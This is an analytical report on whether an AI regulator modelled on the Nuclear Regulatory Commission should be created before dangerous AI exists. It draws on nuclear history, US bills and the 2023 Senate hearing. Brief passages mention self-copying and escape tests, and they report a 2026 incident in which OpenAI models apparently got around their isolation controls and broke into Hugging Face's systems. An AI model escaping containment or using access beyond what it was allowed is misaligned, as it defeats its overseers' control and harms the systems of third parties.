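# Would a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI Be Useful Before Reactor-Like AI Exists?

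## What the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does and what "reactor-like" AI would mean

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the US government agency that licenses and inspects the country's civilian nuclear reactors. Politicians, scholars and executives of AI companies have proposed a similar body for artificial intelligence (AI). In this report, an "NRC analogue" means a public body for AI that can write binding rules, issue licences, carry out inspections, impose penalties and do its own safety research.

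The NRC's rules depend on engineers knowing what a reactor is and roughly how one goes wrong. Researchers disagree about whether any AI system is yet comparable to a reactor, either in how hazardous it is or in how precisely a law could define it. If none is, a government that set up an AI equivalent of the NRC now would be appointing inspectors before the systems they are meant to inspect exist. People who take the risks of AI seriously disagree about whether that would help.

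### Reactors and how they fail

A nuclear reactor is a machine for splitting atoms at a steady rate. When a uranium nucleus absorbs a neutron, it can split, a process called fission. This releases heat and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. At constant power, on average one neutron from each fission causes another fission, so the chain reaction neither dies out nor runs away. A power station uses the heat to make steam and drive a turbine.

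A reactor is dangerous because the fragments of split nuclei are intensely radioactive and keep giving off heat after the operators stop the chain reaction. At first this heat is roughly 6 or 7 percent of full power, or around 200 megawatts in a large plant, and the operators cannot turn it off. If cooling fails, the fuel can melt, and if the vessel and building around it also fail, radioactive material escapes.

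Reactor accidents vary enormously in severity. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, about half of one reactor's core melted without a major release of dangerous radiation, according to the NRC's *Our History*. At Chernobyl in 1986, a badly designed reactor burned in the open. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, puts the toll at roughly 35 deaths soon after the accident, plus about 4,000 projected early deaths from cancer among some five million people who received lower doses.

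### What the NRC does

Most of the NRC's power comes from federal regulations (eCFR) that prohibit anyone in the United States from making, acquiring or possessing a reactor without a licence. A company that wants to build one therefore has to persuade the agency that the plant is safe before it can start. Licensing in this sense, which allows no activity before approval, is a much stronger tool than a power to punish harm afterwards.

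The NRC's *How We Regulate* describes the rest of the agency's work, which comes before and after that decision. The agency writes the regulations that licence-holders must meet and guidance on how to meet them, and it works with industry bodies on technical standards that its rules can cite. Its inspectors check that plants run as their licences require. It combines their findings with performance data to rate each plant, investigates reports of wrongdoing, and sanctions violators. An operations centre stays ready for emergencies. Staff review accidents and other reportable events every day, look for long-term trends, and identify "generic issues", which are safety problems that affect more than one plant. Identifying these issues allows the agency to warn other plants about a fault found at one site.

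The NRC also does its own research, partly to evaluate safety problems in new reactor designs before it has to rule on them. Some of this work concerns reactors that nobody has built, but the NRC can draw on decades of experience with earlier reactors, while an AI regulator would have no comparable experience.

The NRC is changing quickly. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that gave it 18 months to rewrite its regulations and set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors, according to a trade-press account, POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026). By the order's count, the country authorised 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978, and only two new ones have entered commercial operation since. On 11 September 2026 the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its licensing and oversight rules, as Goldberg (2026) reported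 in *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*. The agency is also losing staff, and Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that those leaving were the most senior and experienced, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. Because the agency's pace and habits are changing, a call for "an NRC for AI" should refer to its set of powers.

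### Two meanings of "before reactors"

The NRC arrived late in the history of the technology:

- 1938: Chemists in Berlin discover nuclear fission.
- 1942: Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago runs the first reactor.
- 1946: Congress passes the Atomic Energy Act, which creates the five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and gives the government a virtual monopoly of the technology.
- 1954: Congress replaces that law with one that lets private companies own reactors, and tells the AEC both to promote the industry and to protect the public from it.
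- 1957: The first large civilian power station in the United States starts up at Shippingport, Pennsylvania.
- 1974: Congress votes to abolish the AEC and hand its regulatory work to a new agency, the NRC, which opens on 19 January 1975.

A regulator founded "before reactors" could therefore mean one founded before 1942, when no reactor existed, or one founded between 1942 and 1957, when reactors existed but no large commercial plant did. Nuclear history provides very different evidence about the two cases.

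No nuclear regulator existed before 1942, but scientists did attempt restraint. The physicist Leó Szilárd urged his colleagues to keep fission research secret. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, cites a study in which Grace credits him with limited or ambiguous success at best.

There was already plenty of nuclear regulation before 1957. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes how the AEC set up a regulatory staff soon after the 1954 Act, which quickly drafted rules on radiation, nuclear materials and the qualifications of reactor operators. An advisory Reactor Safeguard Committee had been reviewing the government's own reactors since the late 1940s. The AEC is therefore a precedent for regulating a technology before an industry develops around it,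 but not before the technology itself exists.

From 1946 to 1954, the law allowed no private commercial use of atomic energy, so the government could gain experience with reactors it controlled before it had to judge anyone else's. AI has had no such period, and Hatz lists the dominant role of private industry, in contrast to early state control of nuclear technology, among the differences that scholars raise most often.

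### Three readings of "reactor-like"

The phrase "reactor-like AI" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean a system whose failure could cause a catastrophe, a system that a law can single out for licensing, or a commercial product in wide use, as nuclear power stations eventually became.

In Hatz's review, scholars who compare AI with nuclear technology often base the comparison on the scale of possible harm. Critics tend to object that AI is intangible software, serves countless purposes and is hard to monitor. Both sides can be right, since a technology might be capable of killing very large numbers of people and still be practically impossible to license because nobody can specify where it begins and ends.

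Reactors are unusually easy to define. The eCFR's *§ 50.2 Definitions* defines a reactor in one sentence as any device, other than a bomb, that someone builds or uses to keep fission going in a "self-supporting chain reaction". Whether a given machine does that is a question of physics that an inspector can settle. The NRC's newest licensing framework, which the commission finalised in March 2026, uses a slightly broader definition that still requires fission but not a chain reaction. Even a good definition needs some revision, but both versions clearly exclude coal plants.

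AI is harder to define. *Social Control of Technological Risks* groups it with nanotechnology and synthetic biology as "weakly defined" technologies, where a single name covers a changing collection of methods and uses. Rules written for such a broad category can catch harmless activities and miss dangerous ones. They can also become outdated, as when researchers found ways around clumsy legislative attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research. This problem is serious for a law about "AI" but smaller for a law about frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), since a trained model is a specific thing that a specific company has made. Even so, defining frontier models would not be enough to establish whether the hazard comes from the model itself or from how people use it.

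Reactors acquired the three properties one at a time. Fermi's 1942 machine already met today's legal definition of a reactor, but it first ran at about half a watt and sold no electricity. The capacity for disaster came with the much larger reactors that followed. Wide commercial use came later still. The NRC dates the rapid growth in the number and size of plants to the late 1960s and early 1970s. AI came into mass commercial use first, and whether it has the other two properties is still disputed.

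Licensing makes sense only when a technology is hazardous enough to justify the barrier and defined clearly enough for officials to tell who needs a licence. For an NRC analogue, a reactor-like AI system is therefore one that a law can single out and whose failure could cause a catastrophe. Wide use instead affects how much society has already committed to the technology by the time anyone tries to change it.

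### A body, a rulebook and a licence

Founding a regulator can involve several steps, which a legislature can take separately. It can create an agency with a budget and expert staff who study the technology and advise the government. It can provide for binding rules, such as a duty to report accidents. It can also require companies to obtain a licence before proceeding.

A staffed body needs only a subject worth studying, and it can spend its early years finding out what the hazards are. Writing rules requires a reasonable idea of what conduct to require. Licensing requires a boundary that determines who must apply and a test that officials can use to approve or refuse applications. An objection to licensing AI models in 2026 may therefore be sound without being a reason not to hire fifty engineers to examine them.

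The AEC existed for eight years before it had private reactors to regulate, and it began licensing them without a complete rulebook. According to Walker and Wellock, who worked as NRC historians, the technology was not developed enough for universal standards covering every aspect of reactor engineering. Engineers did not yet know, for example, how radiation would change the materials in a reactor, or how well steel would last under stress there. The AEC therefore judged each application separately and in two steps. It granted a construction permit if the utility gave "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run without undue risk. It then investigated the open questions during construction, and issued an operating licence only when it found that the finished plant met its safety requirements.

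This allowed licensing to start before the science was complete, but it left a great deal to the regulator's discretion. C. Rogers McCullough, who chaired the AEC's outside expert panel, told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether the hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment". An AI regulator could copy the procedure more easily than the judgment, which rested on years of government experience with test reactors.

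### The Collingridge dilemma

The timing problem is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge set out in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. In its early stages a technology can be controlled, but too little is known about its harms to justify controlling it. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). In another passage, quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), Collingridge explains that control is slow because the technology has by then become part of the economy and of social life.

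Congress would face this dilemma in creating an NRC for AI. It could act while AI is still easy to redirect but target the wrong hazard, or it could wait until the hazard is clear, when companies, customers and the armed forces already depend on the systems it wants to change. Nuclear officials worried about acting too early. Willard Libby, an AEC commissioner, warned in 1955 that unnecessary regulation might kill the benefits of atomic energy at birth.

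Much of Collingridge's book, as Genus and Stirling stress, is about how to decide well in ignorance, and he did not conclude that control is hopeless. He advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. He called the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision the "control cost", and recommended options with low fixed costs when nobody can know the control cost in advance. Large machines that take a long time to build and need specialised infrastructure do badly by this standard, and nuclear power was one of his examples.

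Collingridge was writing about technologies, but the same test applies to regulators. A small research body is easy to redirect or close. A mistaken threshold in a statute stays in force until the legislature amends it. A licensing regime is probably the hardest to undo, because the firms that hold licences gain a reason to defend it. Collingridge's principles therefore support acting early most strongly for a research body and least strongly for licensing, unless the harm is so large or sudden that there would be no chance to correct the mistake of waiting too long.

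*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that experience since 1980 has been better than the starkest version of the Collingridge dilemma would predict. Its example of success is civilian nuclear power, which Collingridge regarded as the dilemma's strongest example. The article argues that the risks were poorly understood but well controlled, because engineers could build in several layers of protection, the danger was confined to a small number of facilities with competent operators, and almost everyone agreed that strict control was necessary. It concedes that a few decades without many deaths cannot prove that a rare catastrophe is under control. Broad agreement is the condition AI most obviously lacks. Hatz finds that scholars repeatedly point to the absence of a consensus on AI's risks like the one that followed Hiroshima.

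Supporters of creating an AI equivalent of the NRC early, including the backers of current proposals for an AI commission, argue that governments need to build expertise and legal powers before dangerous systems arrive, because it will be too late afterwards. Opponents argue that a regulator without a well-defined hazard will lock in the wrong rules and burden useful work for little gain in safety. Others would create a body now to test systems, do research and collect incident reports, but delay licensing until there is something definite to license.

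## The case for founding the regulator early

People who want an AI regulator now can concede that no present system is as hazardous as a reactor. Their argument concerns the cost of waiting, and in its strongest form it has five premises:

1. Some AI accidents could be so severe that society cannot afford to learn from them.
2. The habits of developers and customers harden as a technology spreads, which makes safer designs more expensive to adopt.
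3. A regulator needs years to gather people who understand the technology.
4. An industry resists regulation less before it has sunk large investments into working its own way.
5. In an emergency, a standing body with known powers decides more predictably than officials who improvise.

If all five premises are true, a government that waits for reactor-like AI will have to regulate it without trained staff, against an entrenched industry, and perhaps only after a disaster. But only the first premise gives much support to licensing. The others are mainly reasons to hire staff, write some rules and settle emergency powers in advance.

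### Accidents too costly to learn from

Engineers have made many technologies safer by studying how earlier versions failed. The physicist Edward Teller thought trial and error was unacceptable for reactors, and supporters of early regulation say the same about AI systems that could kill very large numbers of people.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a good answer to this in May 2023, although he had come to the Senate to ask for a regulator. He said OpenAI releases its systems while they are still weak so that people and institutions can discover the systems' limits and work out what rules are needed, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. He thought that building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once would go badly. If he is right, small accidents will come first, and governments can write rules as they learn from them.

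Gradual release works only if weak systems fail in the same ways as strong ones, and if somebody collects reports of the failures and acts on them. A company may learn from its own mishaps and tell nobody else. Gradual release therefore strengthens the case for a public body that gathers incident reports, even though it weakens the case for licensing.

Another drawback of waiting for a large accident is that the political response may be slow. Nuclear governance was a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, as Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb*, and AI has not yet caused mass deaths. They hope governments will act without a comparable catastrophe. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich thinks it too simple to say that the shock of the bombings convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several people who shaped early nuclear policy believed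 they could not prevent that spread, and governments took more than a decade after the war to build the first international nuclear authority.

### Habits that harden

Senators at the 2023 hearing were thinking about social media. Section 230, a 1996 US law, shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. Senator Dick Durbin recalled that the government had been inclined to get out of a new industry's way, and said he was unhappy with the outcome, including child exploitation, cyberbullying and online drug sales. Senator Lindsey Graham described a mother who complains to a company three times that her child is being bullied, gets no response, and cannot sue after the child's suicide.

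Section 230 is an awkward example, though, because Congress passed it early. Companies built their businesses around the immunity it gave them, and the rule became at least as hard to change as the technology. Supporters of a regulator can reply that no agency was responsible for revising Section 230, whereas an AI agency could update its own rules. It could do so only if Congress allowed it to, as the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would. The bill covers models above 10^26 computing operations and would let officials adjust that threshold by rule (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*).

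Software may not harden as reactors do, because a developer can patch or retrain a model far faster than a utility can rebuild a plant. But a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot take them back. Klyman and Piliero note that very little can then prevent the model from spreading, and that anyone with the weights can cheaply remove its safeguards by training it further. The argument from hardening is therefore strong for irreversible decisions, such as publishing weights, but much weaker for decisions a company can reverse in its next update.

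### Expertise

Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who testified beside Altman, wanted a cabinet-level organisation. He said existing agencies could each respond in some ways, but there were so many risks and so much to keep up with that somebody needed to work on AI full time. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed, arguing that agencies already had authority in their own fields and that the country should not slow down regulation of present risks. Senator Chris Coons answered that those agencies lacked resources and many of the legal powers they needed.

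House Speaker Mike Johnson objected in September 2026 that Congress is "obviously less qualified" than the people developing the technology, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. This is a reasonable argument against legislators writing technical rules themselves, but a poor one against an agency, because legislators create agencies largely to obtain expertise they lack.

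Finding staff would be the harder problem. When Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he had just proposed, Altman replied that he loved his current job. Kennedy then asked whether anyone else would be qualified, and Altman said OpenAI would be happy to send recommendations. A regulator that recruits on the advice of a company it regulates may become more knowledgeable but less independent. Founding the agency early would give it time to train its own people before it has to approve or refuse anything. Its staff would also need regular access to the newest models, since what they learn from one generation may not apply to the next.

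### Resistance from the industry

At the 2023 hearing, Durbin said he could not remember large companies coming to the Senate before to plead for regulation. Two years later, Altman wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025), and he and executives from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the computing company CoreWeave urged lawmakers to take a hands-off approach (Lima-Strong, 2025, in *Transcript*). The industry had invested heavily in the meantime, so this looks like good evidence that companies resist regulation more once they have more invested.

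Events in 2026 fit the sunk-cost argument less well. By September the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were calling for more government oversight while President Trump resisted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reported that in October Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would let federal authorities block the release of models posing catastrophic risks. The companies' attitudes seem to depend on accidents and politics at least as much as on sunk costs.

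A defender of the premise could reply that companies with more to lose ask for weaker rules. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would also override certain state laws. This suggests that companies now resist a strong regulator rather than any regulator at all, which is a plausible but more modest claim. The premise is also a weaker reason for urgency than it was in 2023, because if sunk investment makes an industry hard to regulate, much of that investment has already happened.

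### A standing body or improvisation

The US government has intervened in AI even without a standing regulator. In June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to Yeni Şafak. A standing regulator could publish in advance its conditions for issuing such an order, and a court could check whether it had followed them.

A president who improvises can also put pressure on a regulator. The NRC has always been an independent agency, yet an executive order set it a deadline for rewriting its regulations. Creating a regulator by statute is not enough to make it predictable. Even so, ordinary administrative law gives companies some protection. The Environmental Protection Agency answers to the president, but it has to publish proposed rules, consider comments on them and defend the results in court.

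Of the five premises, this one probably gained the most support in 2026, because the country saw the government intervene without a regulator. But it is a stronger argument for clear legal powers than for a new agency. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let an existing agency, the Department of Homeland Security, order companies to shut down, suspend or slow dangerous models, according to *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Lieu cited the recent White House clampdowns on models from OpenAI and Anthropic among his reasons, according to another article on his office's site.

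### Altman's licensing agency

The best-known proposal for an early regulator comes from the hearing of 16 May 2023. Graham raised the comparison with the NRC, although Klyman and Piliero credit Altman with it, by asking whether AI tools should need licences, as nuclear power plants do. Altman said that OpenAI had been calling for this and agreed that the regulator should be able to take a licence away.

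When Kennedy asked for specific reforms, Altman proposed three. A new agency would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and enforce safety standards. The standards would include tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers, and a model would have to pass them before release. Independent experts would audit compliance. An OpenAI employee had already suggested calling a US licensing agency the Office for AI Safety and Infrastructure Security, or OASIS, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. The law firm Pillsbury noted that Senators Durbin, Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker supported the idea of a federal agency.

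Altman did not think the models of 2023 needed licences. When Senator Mazie Hirono told him she could not imagine a scheme that would cover such a vast technology, he replied that licensing was for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual task a person can, and that this might take a long time. He was therefore proposing to found the regulator before its main subject existed. He did not explain what it would do in the meantime, or how it would recognise when licensing should begin.

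Altman's own nuclear precedent was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. He used it to argue that international rules for AI are possible, and thought the United States could lead because of its power over the companies and the chip supply. Unlike the NRC, the IAEA does not license reactors, which is the job of national regulators. According to Röhrlich, President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953 partly to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but also to make nuclear technology acceptable despite its risks and to shape the new world order. She adds that states adopted the controls they were willing to accept rather than the most reliable ones available.

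### Khanna, Sunstein and the bills in Congress

On 9 September 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic representative from California, called for a federal AI agency similar to those for nuclear energy and aeroplanes, and for "kill switches" to shut down systems that behave dangerously, according to the Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. On 28 September he announced plans for a bill, named in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) as the Human Control Over AI Act. The bill would ban AI that improves itself without human input until the government has created safeguards. A new agency would write and enforce safety measures, and independent auditors inside every leading laboratory would report directly to it. Developers who disable safeguards or knowingly deploy an unauthorised system would face criminal penalties.

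Khanna's auditors would resemble the NRC's resident inspectors, who work at power plants and can see problems that never appear in a company's written reports. This access would be even more useful in AI, where much of the risk may arise during training and internal use, before a company has a product for a regulator to license.

*The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, sets out a more detailed plan, which he calls preliminary and tentative. He begins with the NRC as a precedent and suggests a commission of five members, because a group deliberates more than a single head and brings in more perspectives. The commission would investigate, require regular reports from companies, write rules that generally weigh costs against benefits, and impose civil penalties. It might have to report on AI's dangers within 90 days of its creation. It would also have explicit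 power to issue emergency rules and orders against imminent or catastrophic threats, probably with court review.

Sunstein says only that the commission "might" have the power to license and that the matter is "not clear". This gap is important because a licence puts the burden of proof on the company, whereas an emergency order requires the regulator to notice a threat and act in time. An order is much less burdensome for harmless projects, but it protects the public only if the commission receives good information and the danger develops slowly enough for officials to respond. Those are demanding conditions to rely on for preventing the intolerable accidents in the first premise.

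Sunstein also considers it unlikely, though not impossible, that Congress could constitutionally give an AI commission the NRC's original independence, which would prevent a president from dismissing its members merely for disagreeing. The Supreme Court has recently rejected most of the legal basis for such agencies, with an exception for the Federal Reserve and perhaps a few others. Sunstein suggests that the president could publicly promise to remove members only for good cause, but admits that nobody could enforce the promise. A commission that relied on such a promise could still gather facts and train staff, but companies would have less reason to expect its decisions to survive an election.

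By the end of 2026, Congress had several other proposals, most of which would give the work to existing departments. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Under their bill, an under secretary of commerce would write rules, evaluate incident reports and license the outside auditors whom the largest developers must hire, but would not license the models themselves. Senator Maria Cantwell published a framework in October that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards body, set the safety standards, with independent audits before developers release the riskiest models, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

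On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the bill that most resembles reactor licensing. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, require federal approval before anyone deploys an advanced system, and permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines partly as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. According to the Los Angeles Times, the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

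Democrats then won both houses in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reported that by 1 December Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte. Her new version would add audits for cases where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The summer's main bipartisan bill was becoming stricter, but even in a friendlier Congress it was not becoming a plan for an AI version of the NRC.

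### Regulation as a deliberate brake

Some people who expect advanced AI to cause human extinction want a regulator for a different reason: regulators slow industries down. Many of them think poorly of regulation in general and believe, for example, that the Food and Drug Administration causes deaths by delaying useful medicines. An AI agency would also delay good things, perhaps including cures for serious diseases. But they consider a long delay worthwhile if the technology is likely to kill everyone before researchers learn how to control it. Vague definitions and pointless paperwork would then be useful, because they would take time away from building more capable systems.

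This argument has almost nothing in common with the ordinary case for early founding except the premise that some accidents would be too severe to tolerate. It holds only if catastrophe is the likely result of continued progress, while the ordinary case requires only a serious possibility. It also assumes that researchers will use the extra time to make AI safer, that the rules will delay dangerous work more than safety work, and that other countries will not take the lead. It does not require the regulator to be expert or predictable. An agency that quickly and correctly approved safe systems would meet the aims of the ordinary case but would not provide the delay this argument depends on.

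Critics object that large companies would capture the agency. These companies can afford lawyers and compliance departments that smaller competitors cannot, and official approval might shield them from blame for risky projects. Defenders reply that a few serious developers would race less than many would, and would agree on safety practices more easily. They also doubt that a mistaken approval would make a system more dangerous than no review would. The argument about racing has some merit, but it depends on the remaining companies cooperating. Defenders also overlook the possibility that, after an official approval, a company, its customers and its insurers would all check less carefully.

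The rules might also stop people working to make AI safer. A broad law could require a small group studying how to control AI to obtain the same permission to experiment with models as a company worth billions. The company would pay for compliance and continue, while the group might have to stop. An exemption for safety research could fail if courts read it narrowly. Defenders answer that regulators usually concentrate on products that reach consumers, and safety researchers seldom sell any. That may well protect the researchers, but rules that take effect only when a product reaches consumers undermine the original plan, because companies can go on training more powerful systems and using them internally with little delay.

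Delay in one country might just let another take the lead. Defenders respond that even a few extra years would be valuable if extinction is at stake, and that governments often copy one another's regulations. The record of copying is mixed. After the European Union adopted its data protection law, California passed a similar one, but the US Congress did not.

Sanders has since argued openly for slowing AI down, and his bill would explicitly pause development of the most advanced systems. A pause is a more direct tool than a deliberately obstructive agency, since legislators can debate it, aim it at particular systems and exempt safety research by name. The pause would last until the new department had established safety rules, so delays in hiring staff or agreeing on those rules would prolong it, even if no one intended that.

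## The case that regulating an unbuilt technology is premature

Many people see no benefit in a regulator that slows AI down, because they do not expect the technology to cause a catastrophe. They often call proposals for an AI agency premature, which can mean any of four things:

- Futility: the dangerous systems do not exist yet, so a regulator would have nothing to inspect.
- Error: officials who write rules before they understand a technology will aim at the wrong hazard.
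- Harm: an agency with no real work will obstruct useful projects to justify its budget.
- Diversion: concern about future systems draws attention away from AI that already hurts people.

The people who make these objections disagree about how much to regulate AI. Those who worry about harm usually want less regulation, while many who worry about diversion want more. The four objections also do not all count equally against a research body, binding rules and licences.

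### Nothing to inspect

The best-known version of the futility objection comes from Andrew Ng, who in 2015 was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. That year he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He thought Mars might become overpopulated one day, but he saw no productive way to work on the problem when nobody had landed on the planet.

Part of this argument is out of date, because an inspector would already have had plenty to examine. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

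Ng's reasoning still applies to more dangerous systems that nobody has built. It depends on the assumption that people cannot usefully prepare for a problem when they know almost nothing about the form it will take. One way to test that assumption is to imagine a nuclear regulator that opened before anyone knew reactors were possible.

### A reactor commission in 1935

Suppose Congress had founded a reactor commission in 1935, three years before the discovery of fission. Its staff could have heard of chain reactions, since Szilárd had thought of one in 1933 and applied for a patent the following year. But he did not know which element would release more than one neutron for each neutron it absorbed. One of his first candidates was beryllium, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. A licensing law based on the best advice of 1935 might have controlled beryllium and ignored uranium, which manufacturers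 used to colour glass and pottery.

Better evidence was available, but physicists had misread it. In 1934 Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and thought they had made new, heavier elements. They had almost certainly split some of the uranium. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but hardly anyone followed this up. A commission that funded unfashionable experiments might have found fission early, but there is no reason to think its staff would have interpreted the evidence better than Fermi did.

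The commission would have had useful work to do on radiation, though. Doctors and manufacturers had been using X-rays and radium for decades. Several women who painted watch dials with radium died in the 1920s, and the industrialist Eben Byers died in 1932 after drinking large amounts of a radium tonic. By 1934 expert committees had proposed limits on daily exposure. The commission could have paid for research on shielding, measuring doses, and the effects of neutrons, which the new particle accelerators were producing in growing numbers.

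That research would have been valuable within a decade. The Manhattan Project adopted existing X-ray limits, and its doctors drew on experience with radium to decide how much plutonium a worker's body could safely hold. Small committees were already doing some of this work without a commission, so Congress would have been adding money and staff to an existing effort.

The commission could not have worked out how to control a reactor. Most neutrons from fission emerge almost instantly, and in a typical power reactor one generation of neutrons follows another after roughly a ten-thousandth of a second. If each generation were 0.1 percent larger than the last, then after one second, or 10,000 generations, the power would have grown by a factor of 1.001^10,000, or about 22,000, which is too fast for any operator to react.

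Reactors are controllable because about 0.65 percent of the neutrons from uranium-235 fission are released late, by fragments that take seconds or longer to decay. As long as the chain reaction needs these delayed neutrons to keep going, a 0.1 percent excess of neutrons in each generation doubles the power in roughly 40 seconds, slow enough for control rods to work. Physicists found delayed neutrons in 1939. A commission set up before then, even if it had guessed everything else about fission, might have concluded that reactors were uncontrollable and refused every application.

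Xenon poisoning took even longer to appear. Fission leads to the formation of xenon-135, a gas that absorbs neutrons so strongly that it can stop a chain reaction. Fermi's first reactor ran at too low a power to reveal the problem. In September 1944 the first large plutonium-producing reactor, at Hanford in Washington State, started up and then lost power. Physicists soon identified xenon as the cause, and engineers were able to overcome it because DuPont had left room for more fuel than the original design needed. Nobody could have written a rule about xenon in 1935, but a regulator could have asked for generous margins without knowing which problems they would solve.

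Ng's reasoning is therefore not a good argument against a research body, as long as something close to the future hazard already exists to study. It does hold against licensing, because the commission could not have identified the right material or judged a design. It also holds against some rules but not others. Exposure limits set before reactors existed still applied to them, but a rule about control rods would have been guesswork.

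*Radical Optionality*, a paper about preparing for transformative AI, answers the futility objection by pointing out that institutions take years to build. Judging by the 1935 commission, an early start solves only part of that problem, because the commission could have trained radiation experts in advance but not reactor engineers. The AI equivalents of radiation protection are probably skills such as testing models for dangerous abilities and investigating incidents, which a regulator would need whatever the next systems look like.

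### Rules aimed at the wrong hazard

In *Rules for Robots*, published in 2023 by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, the economist James Broughel criticised, among other proposals, a federal AI agency and licences for advanced models. He complained that supporters of these ideas had neither shown that a problem existed nor explained how their solutions would work. He described this approach as "Ready! Fire! Aim!", a phrase that William Reilly, a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency, used for officials who adopt a solution before they understand the problem.

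Broughel wants regulators to follow four steps, which he takes from decades of US government practice: demonstrate a problem, define the outcome they want, list the alternatives (including doing nothing) and rank them. This is sensible advice for most regulation, but for the first step he asks for proof that the problem is severe or systemic and will not accept isolated examples. Regulators cannot provide that proof for an accident that has never happened, however bad it would be.

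Broughel recognizes some of this difficulty. He prefers to wait and see, but admits that waiting may not work for existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival, although he presumes there would be early signs. He also accepts strict precautions against harms that are fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, such as those from software that would make it easy to create dangerous pathogens. But someone has to look for the early signs and judge whether a model could help make a pathogen. His exceptions are therefore a good argument for a body with technical staff and access to the models.

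Broughel also compares prevention, which relies on regulation, with resilience, which relies on markets and on a society rich enough to absorb shocks. He finds that resilience does better in four of his eight scenarios and that prevention never clearly wins, so he makes resilience the default. This argument is weak because counting scenarios leaves out how likely and how harmful each one is. One probable catastrophe should outweigh several scenarios in which AI is harmless and regulation wastes money.

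The error objection is much stronger against detailed rules. Broughel found little evidence in 2023 that more computing power meant more risk, but the FRONTIER Act still uses computing power to decide which models to cover. If researchers learn to build dangerous models with less computation, the threshold will miss those models. The bill would let officials adjust the threshold, which is a reasonable answer. A law that fixed both the threshold and the tests would be much harder to defend.

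A threshold on models may also be the wrong kind of rule. The Internet Governance Project's *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* (2025) criticised a state advisory group for targeting advanced models rather than specific applications. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) accepted that AI is risky but asked "where the risk attaches", and complained that people still discuss governing AI as if it were a single thing. On this view, officials could understand AI well and still choose the wrong target for regulation.

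### A department of electricity

The Spectator Australia's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025) argues for regulating AI's applications by comparing AI with electricity. In its example, a government in 1900 creates a Department of Electricity to write one code for every use of electric power. The department would have needed rules for houses, telephones, toys, toasters and eventually aeroplanes, and the task would have been too complex to manage. Governments instead put wiring rules into building codes and toaster rules into product safety law. People still die from electric shocks, but the article argues that this approach worked better than a single code or no regulation would have.

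The article treats the Atomic Energy Commission as a real department of electricity because it was responsible for both military and civilian uses of atomic energy. It notes that many analysts blame the commission and the NRC for the slowdown in reactor building. It also warns against the opposite mistake of giving technology companies special exemptions. Congress restricted taxes on internet commerce in 1998 to protect an industry it thought was fragile, and the article suggests Amazon would have flourished without the help.

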